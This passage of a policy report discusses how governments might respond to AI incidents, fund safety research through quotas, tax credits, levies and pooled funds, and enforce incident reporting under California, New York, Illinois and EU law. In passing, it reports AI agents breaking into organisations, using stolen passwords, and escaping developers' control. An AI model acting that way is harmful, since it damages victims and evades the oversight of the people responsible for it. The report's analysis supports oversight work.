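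The comparison with oil spills is weaker for containment. A boom works around any tanker, but an outside team cannot shut down agents safely without knowing the developer's systems. Outsiders can help most by tracing what the agents did outside those systems, contacting victims and checking the developer's analysis.

Approved plans can also be worthless. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the same Act required, listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had been dead for years. The oil industry had prepared mainly to clean up oil on the surface, and had no equipment ready to cap a well a mile underwater. An AI plan could fail in the same way if it covered only the kind of escape that had happened before and regulators never tested it against a new kind.

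### A shared AI response team

A standing incident response team would need specialists in model behaviour, computer security and communication with victims. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, so covering all three roles would take about 15, and long investigations would require more. Small developers would benefit most from such a team, because the largest developers already employ people with these skills.

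The team would also need access to developers' logs and models, under terms agreed in advance, and reliable funding that did not depend on the goodwill of the company under investigation. The most contentious issue is how much authority it should have. A developer could send away a team that can only advise, but a team that can order a shutdown might wrongly interrupt a service that thousands of businesses use. A compromise would be to let the team demand access and require developers to preserve evidence, but leave shutdown orders to a regulator or a court.

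No existing team appears to have all of this. CISA helps victims of cyberattacks, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has renamed to fit its "super intelligence" terminology, tests models under voluntary agreements. METR has experienced investigators but works only where it is invited. NIST plans a community of interest on AI incidents, which would exchange lessons and shape guidance but would not send people to an emergency. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, according to Hoefer. That process would not itself provide a response team.

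The gap remains despite earlier warnings. Somani, Friedman and colleagues argued in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND report, that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risk from such incidents. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan called for building AI into existing incident-response doctrine, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) noted in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST workshop presentation. NIST describes the October guidance as progress on that recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance gives companies a common set of instructions but does not provide anyone for them to call if they cannot carry those instructions out.

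## Who pays for safety work

A response team, an independent investigator and a regulator that understands incident reports would all need steady funding, as would research that might prevent incidents. Governments can require AI companies to pay for this work, reward them for paying, or leave it to donors. How the money is spent matters as much as how it is raised, since paying a regulator's staff does not fund research or help victims.

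| Method | Who pays | What sets the amount | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | The developer | A share of its research budget | The developer |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers, for part of the cost | A share of qualifying research | The developer |
| Voluntary fund | Companies and philanthropists | The donors' choice | The fund's managers |
| Pooled assessment fund | Developers | A share of capital spending | An independent nonprofit |
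| Assessment fee | Large frontier developers | The regulator's costs | The regulator |
| Compensation fund | A whole industry | A charge on its product | A public agency |

### A quota for research

In October 2023, prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed that companies and governments devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use, according to Insurance Journal. The researchers also wanted companies to be legally liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent.

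Under a one-third quota, a company with a $10 billion research budget would have to spend $3.33 billion on safety, or $1 for every $2 of other research. If the company saw no commercial value in the safety work, the quota would act like a 50% tax on its other research. Its competitors would face the same rule, so none could get ahead by neglecting safety.

Nobody outside the companies knows how close they are to spending a third of their research budgets on safety. US accounting rules make listed companies report their total research spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, says developers spend substantially more on capabilities than on safety, but gives no totals. The version of the 2023 proposal published in *Science* in 2024 estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. If spending followed the same pattern, a company with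 a $10 billion research budget would spend $100 million to $300 million on safety, and would need to spend 11 to 33 times as much to meet the quota. But publications are a poor guide to spending, because companies keep much of their most expensive research secret.

The company might also meet the quota by changing its labels. Suppose its accounts contain these items:

| Existing work | Yearly spending |
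|---|---|
| Research on deception and loss of control | $300 million |
| Training models to follow instructions | $1,200 million |
| Protecting data centres and model weights | $900 million |
| Content filters, moderation and legal compliance | $950 million |
| **Total** | **$3,350 million** |

Each item could reasonably count as "safety and ethical use". The company could count them all and exceed the quota by about $17 million without funding any new experiments. It could also shrink the budget used to calculate the quota. Reclassifying $1 billion of model training from "research" to "product development" would cut the required safety spending by $333 million.

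A narrower definition would make this harder, but someone would have to decide which experiments qualified. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is one example that is hard to classify. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it then helped make chatbots commercially successful. An accountant can confirm that a company paid ten engineers to work on it, but not whether their purpose was safety.

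A quota also measures spending rather than results. A company that had to increase its safety budget elevenfold within a year would struggle to hire enough qualified people and would probably spend most of the money on computing. The three state laws and the EU AI Act contain no quota. Requiring companies to publish their safety spending by category would be a much smaller step. It would not raise spending by itself, but it would at least show outsiders what each company counts as safety.

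### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote in a resignation post quoted by Haykel that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to 20% and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

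The pledge covered only computing capacity "secured to date", a considerable limit that many descriptions, including Haykel's, leave out. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and tripled it every year. The team's 20 units would be 20% of the total in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. OpenAI could have met the exact terms of the pledge while giving the team a rapidly shrinking share of its capacity.

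The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so a team with very little computing power in its first year could not prove that OpenAI had broken it. A legal version would need a schedule and a rule for what happens as capacity grows. It would be easier to check than a quota on money, because a computing cluster's records normally show which team ran each job and for how long. An inspector could compare those records with the promised share, although a safety team might still run jobs that mainly improved a product.

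### The 25% tax credit

With a tax credit, the company decides whether to fund safety work, and taxpayers cover part of the cost. In March 2025 ARI began urging Republicans in Congress to add its proposed 25% credit to that year's budget package. Axios thought lawmakers would accept a financial incentive more readily than new rules, in which Republicans had almost no interest. Congress passed the package in July without the credit.

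Only companies that raise their spending qualify, but ARI's two-page proposal does not specify whether the 25% applies to all of a company's qualifying research or only to the increase. Haykel's worked example applies it to the full amount, so a fictional company with $40 million of qualifying research gets $10 million. A company that raised its spending from $100 million to $120 million would therefore get $30 million, not $5 million.

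But Haykel then describes the $10 million as a "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income, and an exemption is worth much less than a credit. A $30 million credit cuts a tax bill by $30 million, while exempting $30 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax cuts it by only $6.3 million.

| Reading of the proposal | Benefit to the company | Public cost per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
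| Credit on all $120 million | $30 million | $1.50 |
| Tax exemption for 25% of the $120 million | $6.3 million | 32 cents |
| Credit on the $20 million increase | $5 million | 25 cents |

The last column assumes that the company would otherwise have kept its spending at $100 million. If it had planned to spend $120 million anyway, the public would get no extra research for its money. This is a serious problem in an industry where budgets are growing so fast that most developers would pass the test without changing their plans.

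A true credit on the total would also create a cliff. A company that spent exactly $100 million two years in a row would get nothing in the second year, but spending one more dollar would get it $25 million. The credit would reward uneven spending too. A company that spent $100 million every year would never qualify, while one that alternated between $80 million and $120 million would collect $30 million every other year for the same amount of research.

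The main US research credit reduces both problems. Its simplified form gives companies 14% of their research spending above half their average for the previous three years. Because the baseline is an average, a company gains much less by moving a project from one year to the next, and the credit starts small and grows gradually. ARI could have used the same structure with a higher rate.

Companies could relabel ordinary product research as safety work here too. ARI lists eight qualifying fields, including data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". A study of how office workers use a chatbot could count as collaboration research, even though any software company would do it to improve its product. The publication requirement limits this, because outsiders can judge whether the research deserved support. Companies would also have to maintain a public safety framework, which large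 frontier developers must now do under the state laws without being paid for it.

Companies that make no profit owe no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would do little for them. Haykel suggests the government could pay them the credit in cash or let them sell it to other companies. Small laboratories would benefit most from this, but it would also send public money to developers that lose billions while racing to build more capable models.

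### Voluntary funds and grants

Donations don't require a legal definition, because each donor decides what to support. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. Anthropic alone would take in $10 million in about two hours at the revenue rate it reported in May 2026. The fund pays independent researchers, for example to develop tests for dangerous capabilities.

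| Funder and date | Announced amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum and philanthropists, October 2023 | More than $10 million | Independent safety research |
| OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, December 2023 | $10 million | Research on controlling superhuman AI |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | About $40 million | Technical safety research |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, July 2025 | £15 million | Alignment research |
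| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and "AI resilience" |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading. The first four are calls for research proposals, and the British one mixes public money with contributions from companies and charities. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is more than 300 times as large as the other four combined, but it has no deadline and no fixed division between curing diseases and making AI safer. Research on AI resilience would get $100 million a year if the foundation spent the money evenly over 25 years and gave a tenth to AI, or $2.5 billion a year if it spent the money over five years and gave half to AI.

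Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was for years the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so many research groups could have lost most of their income if his family had changed its mind. Company grants carry a similar risk, because a developer can end a grant programme when its profits fall or when the researchers publish something it dislikes.

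Donors can still support an unusual idea within weeks, long before a government agency could define it well enough to write a rule. They can also pay people to criticise the government, which an agency may be reluctant to do. A compulsory fund might displace some of these gifts, as the crowding-out experiments suggest, and it would probably choose projects that are less likely to fail. Voluntary money therefore suits early research better than services such as incident response, which need continuous funding to keep a team available.

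### A common fund for evaluators

The most obvious customers for AI evaluators are the companies whose models they judge. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. An AI evaluator that relies on one developer for most of its income has a similar reason to soften a bad report.

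Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. The contribution would rise with investment, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

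Capital spending is a convenient basis for the charge, but it treats developers unevenly. A developer that builds its own data centres for $20 billion would owe $10 million. A rival that rented the same computing from a cloud provider would record the rent as an operating cost and might owe nothing, even if its models were more dangerous. Basing the charge on total computing spending, whether owned or rented, would treat the two alike.

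The best evidence that this arrangement can work comes from a study of factory pollution audits. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own environmental auditor, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories then polluted less. But inspectors also repeated some of the measurements, so these results cannot be attributed to central payment alone. Checking an AI model for hidden dangers is also much harder than repeating a smoke measurement.

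Paying evaluators from a pool would leave other conflicts of interest in place. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there, or may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. They propose rotating evaluators after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference. One drawback of rotation is that an evaluator who has spent a year learning how one company's systems work will notice things that a newcomer would miss.

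Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit manage the fund, with advice from both industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute ran at first, is a precedent. Contributions under Koivula and Tlaie's plan would be voluntary, however, so a developer that disliked an assessment could leave. The remaining members might then hesitate to pay for criticism that their competitor had escaped. If the law required a levy instead, companies could no longer threaten to leave. Anthropic's proposal for a state-managed fund in California goes in this direction.

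METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and relies on donations instead. This protects its independence from the companies, but its funding could suffer if donors' priorities change. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators.

### New York's assessment fee

New York already has a compulsory payment, although it funds the regulator, not evaluators. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Lawmakers added the charge late, and neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law contained it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

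The RAISE Act requires "pro rata", or proportional, shares but does not specify what they are proportional to. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will collect the fee, charges other industries under clearer rules. Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they receive in the state, while banks and virtual-currency businesses pay whatever proportions the head of the department considers "just and reasonable", according to the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022). Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2914* (2022) gives the same wording for companies that manage prescription-drug benefits. The RAISE Act adopts neither formula, so the department, which has the power to make rules on the subject, will have to choose one.

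The choice could move millions of dollars from one company to another. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, including new computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Suppose the state charges three companies that amount in total, though the actual charge may be higher or lower. One is a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue, $20 billion of it from AI. The other two are AI specialists with revenues of $40 billion and $1 billion.

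| Basis of division | Conglomerate | Large specialist | Small specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.47 million | $3.47 million | $3.47 million |
| Total revenue | $9.43 million | $0.94 million | $0.02 million |
| AI revenue | $3.41 million | $6.82 million | $0.17 million |

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but the small specialist would pay the most relative to its revenue, at about 0.35%, roughly 400 times the conglomerate's rate. Splitting the cost by total revenue would also be easy to administer, because the department needs that figure to decide who counts as a large frontier developer. However, the conglomerate would pay 91% of the cost, mainly because it sells advertising or groceries. AI revenue comes closest to the activity the state oversees, but a company that bundles an AI assistant into a software subscription can partly decide how much of the price is for AI.

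All of these amounts are small for a large developer. Even $6.82 million is 0.017% of the large specialist's revenue. The fee is therefore unlikely to slow AI development or drive companies out of the state, but it is also far too small to fund much research.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information, which is trivial for a company of this size. If a developer does not pay its assessment, the office can charge it an amount equal to what it owes. More importantly, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027.

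A developer could avoid the fee by keeping every model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state would then recover its costs from the remaining developers, who would have to pay more. In the example, if the large specialist left the group and the state divided its costs by AI revenue, the conglomerate's bill would rise from $3.41 million to $9.90 million. Companies therefore have a financial reason to tell the state about a competitor that should be paying. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would apply the law to any developer that spent over $1 billion on models in three years. If the developers this added also had to pay the fee, each existing payer's share would fall.

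The fee covers only part of the state's work on AI safety. New York has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the regulator review developers' safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the budget for implementing the act. The regulator will therefore depend on donors for some of its technical expertise, even though it will have a guaranteed income from the companies it oversees.

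### When companies pay their regulator

An assessment fee spares taxpayers the cost of overseeing wealthy companies, but it may also make the regulator reluctant to offend them. American experience suggests that this risk depends on whether the companies can negotiate the fee or pay a different regulator instead.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and a full application now costs more than $4 million. These fees cover about two thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for. These negotiations have mainly produced deadlines for reviewing applications. Review times roughly halved during the first decade, which helped patients as well as companies.

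The industry's influence was most visible in a restriction that, until 2002, barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs for side effects after approval. Such monitoring protects patients but does not help get a product to market. The deadlines may also have led to hurried decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the paper's data.

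Nuclear operators have less power to bargain over fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges them roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and bills companies more than $300 an hour for work such as reviewing a licence application. Congress decides how much the Commission may spend before the Commission recovers nearly all of it from the industry, so an operator that resents an inspection cannot reduce the Commission's budget by refusing to pay.

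Operators have still influenced the fee system through Congress. As reactors closed, the operators of those that remained faced larger shares of the Commission's costs, much as New York's developers would if one of them dropped out. Congress responded in 2019 by capping the annual fee for each reactor. Applicants also pay for reviews by the hour, so every question from a reviewer adds to their bill. Careful reviews of unfamiliar designs cost the most, which falls hardest on new companies. Congress has since cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors.

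The worst case of fee funding comes from banking, where companies could choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15% of its revenue. Banks could move to another federal regulator by changing their charter, taking their fees with them. A Senate investigation found that the office identified hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual over several years but did little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual's failure in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

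New York's fee avoids the most dangerous of these features. Developers do not pay for approvals, so the office owes them no timely decision in return, and a developer that moves to a more lenient state must still pay unless it keeps its models out of New York. But very few developers will pay the fee. If one company supplied two thirds of the office's income, as the large specialist does in the example, officials would know which company paid most of their salaries. The law's cost-recovery rule gives them some protection, since the other developers would have to make up the difference if that company left.

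Companies can also influence a regulator through their expertise. A regulator that pays ordinary public salaries will struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a developer, and may come to rely on the companies to explain their own technology. A larger fee could reduce this dependence by paying for better staff. The size of New York's budget is therefore a bigger worry than its source. At a full cost of $250,000 a person, $10.4 million would pay for about 40 people even if the state spent nothing on computer systems.

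### Money for victims

A business harmed by an AI agent can sue the developer if it knows which developer to sue and can afford the case. Neither New York's fee nor Illinois's sets any money aside for such victims. By contrast, the US federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for clean-up and compensates people when the polluter is unknown, refuses to pay or has reached its limit of liability. The fund's main income has come from a tax on oil of a few cents a barrel, most recently nine.

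The company responsible for a spill still has to pay. The fund compensates the victims first and then tries to recover the money from the polluter, so a fishing business does not have to wait years for a court to decide who was at fault. Oil companies pay the tax, but a Coast Guard office decides the claims. This has kept the companies' influence over individual cases low. They appear to have had more influence over the tax itself, which Congress let expire at the end of 1994 and did not bring back until 2006. It has lapsed again since then.

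A fund of this kind would suit incidents in which nobody can tell whose agent did the damage, as happened at first with the Hugging Face breach. A 0.1% charge on $100 billion of annual AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough to compensate 500 break-in victims if repairs and lost business cost them $200,000 each on average.

A levy on AI has no obvious unit equivalent to a barrel of oil. Each barrel carries a broadly similar pollution risk, but a million chatbot answers about cooking are much less dangerous than one agent with stolen passwords. A charge on revenue would make the sellers of harmless products subsidise the developers of risky agents. It would also miss unreleased models, which earn nothing, even though such models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. Claims would also be harder to prove. Oil on a beach is easy to identify, but a deleted database might be the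 work of an AI agent, a human hacker or a careless employee.

The US nuclear industry collects some of its compensation money only after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator carries its own insurance. If the damage exceeds that cover, every operator has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Operators therefore have a strong financial reason to worry about safety at one another's plants, and they can use the money for other purposes until an accident happens. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to share warnings, since one company's failure could cost all of them money. But it would work only if the other developers could still pay after a disaster. A disaster serious enough to trigger the rule might also cause investors to abandon the whole AI industry, so lawmakers would have to require insurance or some other guarantee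 in advance.

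## How the duties are enforced

Deadlines and forms achieve little if a company that discovers a reportable incident is better off keeping quiet. Enforcement therefore depends on the size of the penalty for not reporting and the chance of being caught.

### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Let *C* be what a report costs the company in delays, lost customers and lawsuits. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities find out if the company stays silent, *F* the fine for not reporting, and *R* the company's other losses if its silence comes out, such as cancelled contracts. A company that weighs only money will report when

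*C* < *p*(*F* + *R*)

Suppose a report would cost $20 million and the chance of discovery is 40%. If the fine is the only loss, it has to exceed $50 million, because 40% of $50 million is $20 million. If discovery would also cost the company $30 million in cancelled contracts, a fine of just over $20 million is enough.

| Law | Maximum fine for failing to report | Average cost of silence at a 40% chance of discovery |
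|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $400,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $400,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| EU, company with €1 billion in yearly turnover | €30 million | €12 million |
| EU, company with €40 billion in yearly turnover | €1.2 billion | €480 million |

The state figures come from Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and KPMG. The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At a 40% chance of discovery, the expected fine at that maximum exceeds a €20 million reporting cost only for companies with turnover above about €1.67 billion. The largest developers are far above that threshold.

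The state fines are far below the $50 million in the example. New York's legislature originally chose maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which lawmakers later cut to match California's more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original maximums would have been less than the $50 million.

A developer that covers up an incident can break more than one rule. California separately penalises a developer for failing to report an incident, breaching its own framework and making certain false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that did all three might owe $3 million, which is still a small penalty.

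The state fines look more adequate when reporting costs a company little. California's form is short, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. If a report cost the company only $200,000, a $1 million fine would be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 20%. The fines may therefore get companies to report minor embarrassments but not the incidents they most want to hide.

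### What the formula leaves out

Many companies obey the law without calculating whether it pays, and managers often have more to lose from a scandal than shareholders do. The formula also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, although a company can lower it by restricting who knows about an incident or deleting records. Larger fines increase the incentive to do this. Halving the chance of discovery from 40% to 20% would save a company $200,000 on average if the fine were $1 million, and $10 million if it were $50 million.

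A company can only report incidents it knows about, so a heavy fine for failing to report them gives it another reason not to look for incidents.

Heavy fines, like the fear of lawsuits, can make reports less candid, because a company that risks a $50 million fine for a misleading report will leave out its engineers' early guesses about the cause. Legislators can limit this damage by reserving the largest fines for deliberate silence and treating honest mistakes in a report leniently. Safe harbours for companies that report promptly are based on the same reasoning.

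Raising the chance of discovery avoids some of these problems. If it rose from 40% to 80%, the fine needed in the example would fall from $50 million to $25 million. But even if the authorities discovered every hidden incident, a $1 million fine alone would not be enough to make a company file a report that cost it $20 million.

### Ways to discover a hidden incident

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large US companies are detected. Fraud is a loose comparison, because an AI incident may have a victim who notices it immediately or no visible victim. Still, the estimate suggests that a 40% chance of discovery is not especially pessimistic.

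Several weak detection methods can together reveal more hidden incidents than any one of them alone. Suppose victims reveal 10% of hidden incidents, employees 20% and auditors 20%. If the three work independently, the chance that at least one reveals a given incident is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 42%. In practice their failures overlap, since an incident that left no logs could escape all three.

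| Means of discovery | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | In SB 53 and employment law | In general employment law only | In SB 315 | In the EU whistleblower directive |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Official access to records | Mainly the attorney general's investigations | Mainly the attorney general's investigations | Mainly the attorney general's investigations | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
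| Reports from outsiders | Public reporting channel | Public reporting channel | Public reporting channel | Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office |

**Whistleblowers.** Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has hidden an incident. In California, any employee who reasonably believes that their company broke SB 53 can report the violation to the authorities, and the law forbids the company from retaliating. If the employee sues over retaliation, the company may have to prove that it acted for other reasons.

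Whistleblowers have less protection when the company has broken no law. SB 53 then covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and only if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that this definition could include most of a company's security staff or just a few members of its safety team. An engineer who foresaw 49 deaths might have no protection, because that number is below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

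California's SB 53 does not protect contractors who act as whistleblowers, although developers often hire contractors to test models. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that don't involve a legal violation. A contractor who tests models may therefore be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California.

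Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update those who report each month on the company's response, and inform the board about the reports every quarter. These duties may get a problem fixed without a public dispute, and the board updates make it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told.

The penalty for retaliation is the weakest part. California's labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. An employee can also sue for damages, but may spend years in court and struggle to find another job in a small industry. None of the three state acts offers whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $1 million fine would be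 $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a few months.

Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The summaries should give the first indication of how many employees use the new protection, though a low number could mean either that companies behave well or that employees are afraid to report.

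The yearly audits in Illinois will start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to KPMG, the audits will check compliance with the law's requirements for frontier AI frameworks. The developer will have 30 days to publish the results, and must keep the unredacted report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

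An auditor could compare a sample of monitoring alerts with the incidents the company reported. If the company had improperly dismissed one alert in 100, a random sample of 200 would include at least one improperly dismissed alert about 87% of the time. But if it had hidden a single serious incident among 10,000 alerts, the same sample would include it only 2% of the time. Auditors would do better to concentrate on alerts that engineers marked as severe or closed unusually quickly. Audits also come late, since an incident hidden in January 2027 will be at least a year old when the first audit begins.

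California's SB 53 has no routine compliance checks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. LawAI adds that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. The office is acquiring expertise, since one contributor to the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now works there.

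The European Commission is in a stronger position because, since August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But access to a model may not reveal a past incident, so the Commission also needs to know which logs to request. Evaluators embedded at some US companies can read such logs, but only because those companies agreed to it.

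**Victims and the public.** Victims can expose an incident themselves, as Hugging Face did when it announced its breach before OpenAI admitted responsibility. But this is unreliable, because some organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published what it promised. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Anyone could check this by comparing the commitment with OpenAI's website, but nobody outside the company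 could make a similar check for an unreported escape.

### Enforcement so far

California has not announced a fine or lawsuit under SB 53 in the 11 months the law has been in force. California's action against OpenAI uses older laws. The state described a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company and asked anyone with information to come forward (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

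When California sued OpenAI about seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta's office said the company had still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The dispute shows why records that a company must keep and hand over on request could be more useful than a general power to ask questions.

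California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the roughly 80 known incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers about safety and counted each customer. This older law could therefore produce a far larger penalty than SB 53, but nobody can predict the amount with much confidence.

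The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

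The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. This power gives it access to evidence, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally obtains an order first, and each later breach of that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order.

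The EU's AI Act allows large fines, but the EU has not yet fined a developer over an AI incident. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal case would test the companies' strongest defence, which is that the Act's research exemption covers testing of unreleased models.

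Authorities have so far acted mainly on incidents that the companies or their victims had already made public. This is understandable, because public incidents supply the evidence for a case, but it raises *C* for companies that disclose without raising *p* for those that keep quiet.

### The October 2026 demand for notification

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a new set of incidents, the White House's AI task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and warned of unspecified consequences (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the task force also told Axios that reporting was a national-security duty and not optional. It adds that the account did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions it might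 impose.

A president or a task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. The power has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Neither Eastland nor UA.News identifies a statute that requires the notification the task force demanded. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting requirements. This suggests that no general duty to report existed at the time.

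In January 2024, the Biden administration began requiring some developers to give the Commerce Department safety-test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January 2025. His administration could try to use the same Act, but companies might challenge its application to AI incidents in court.

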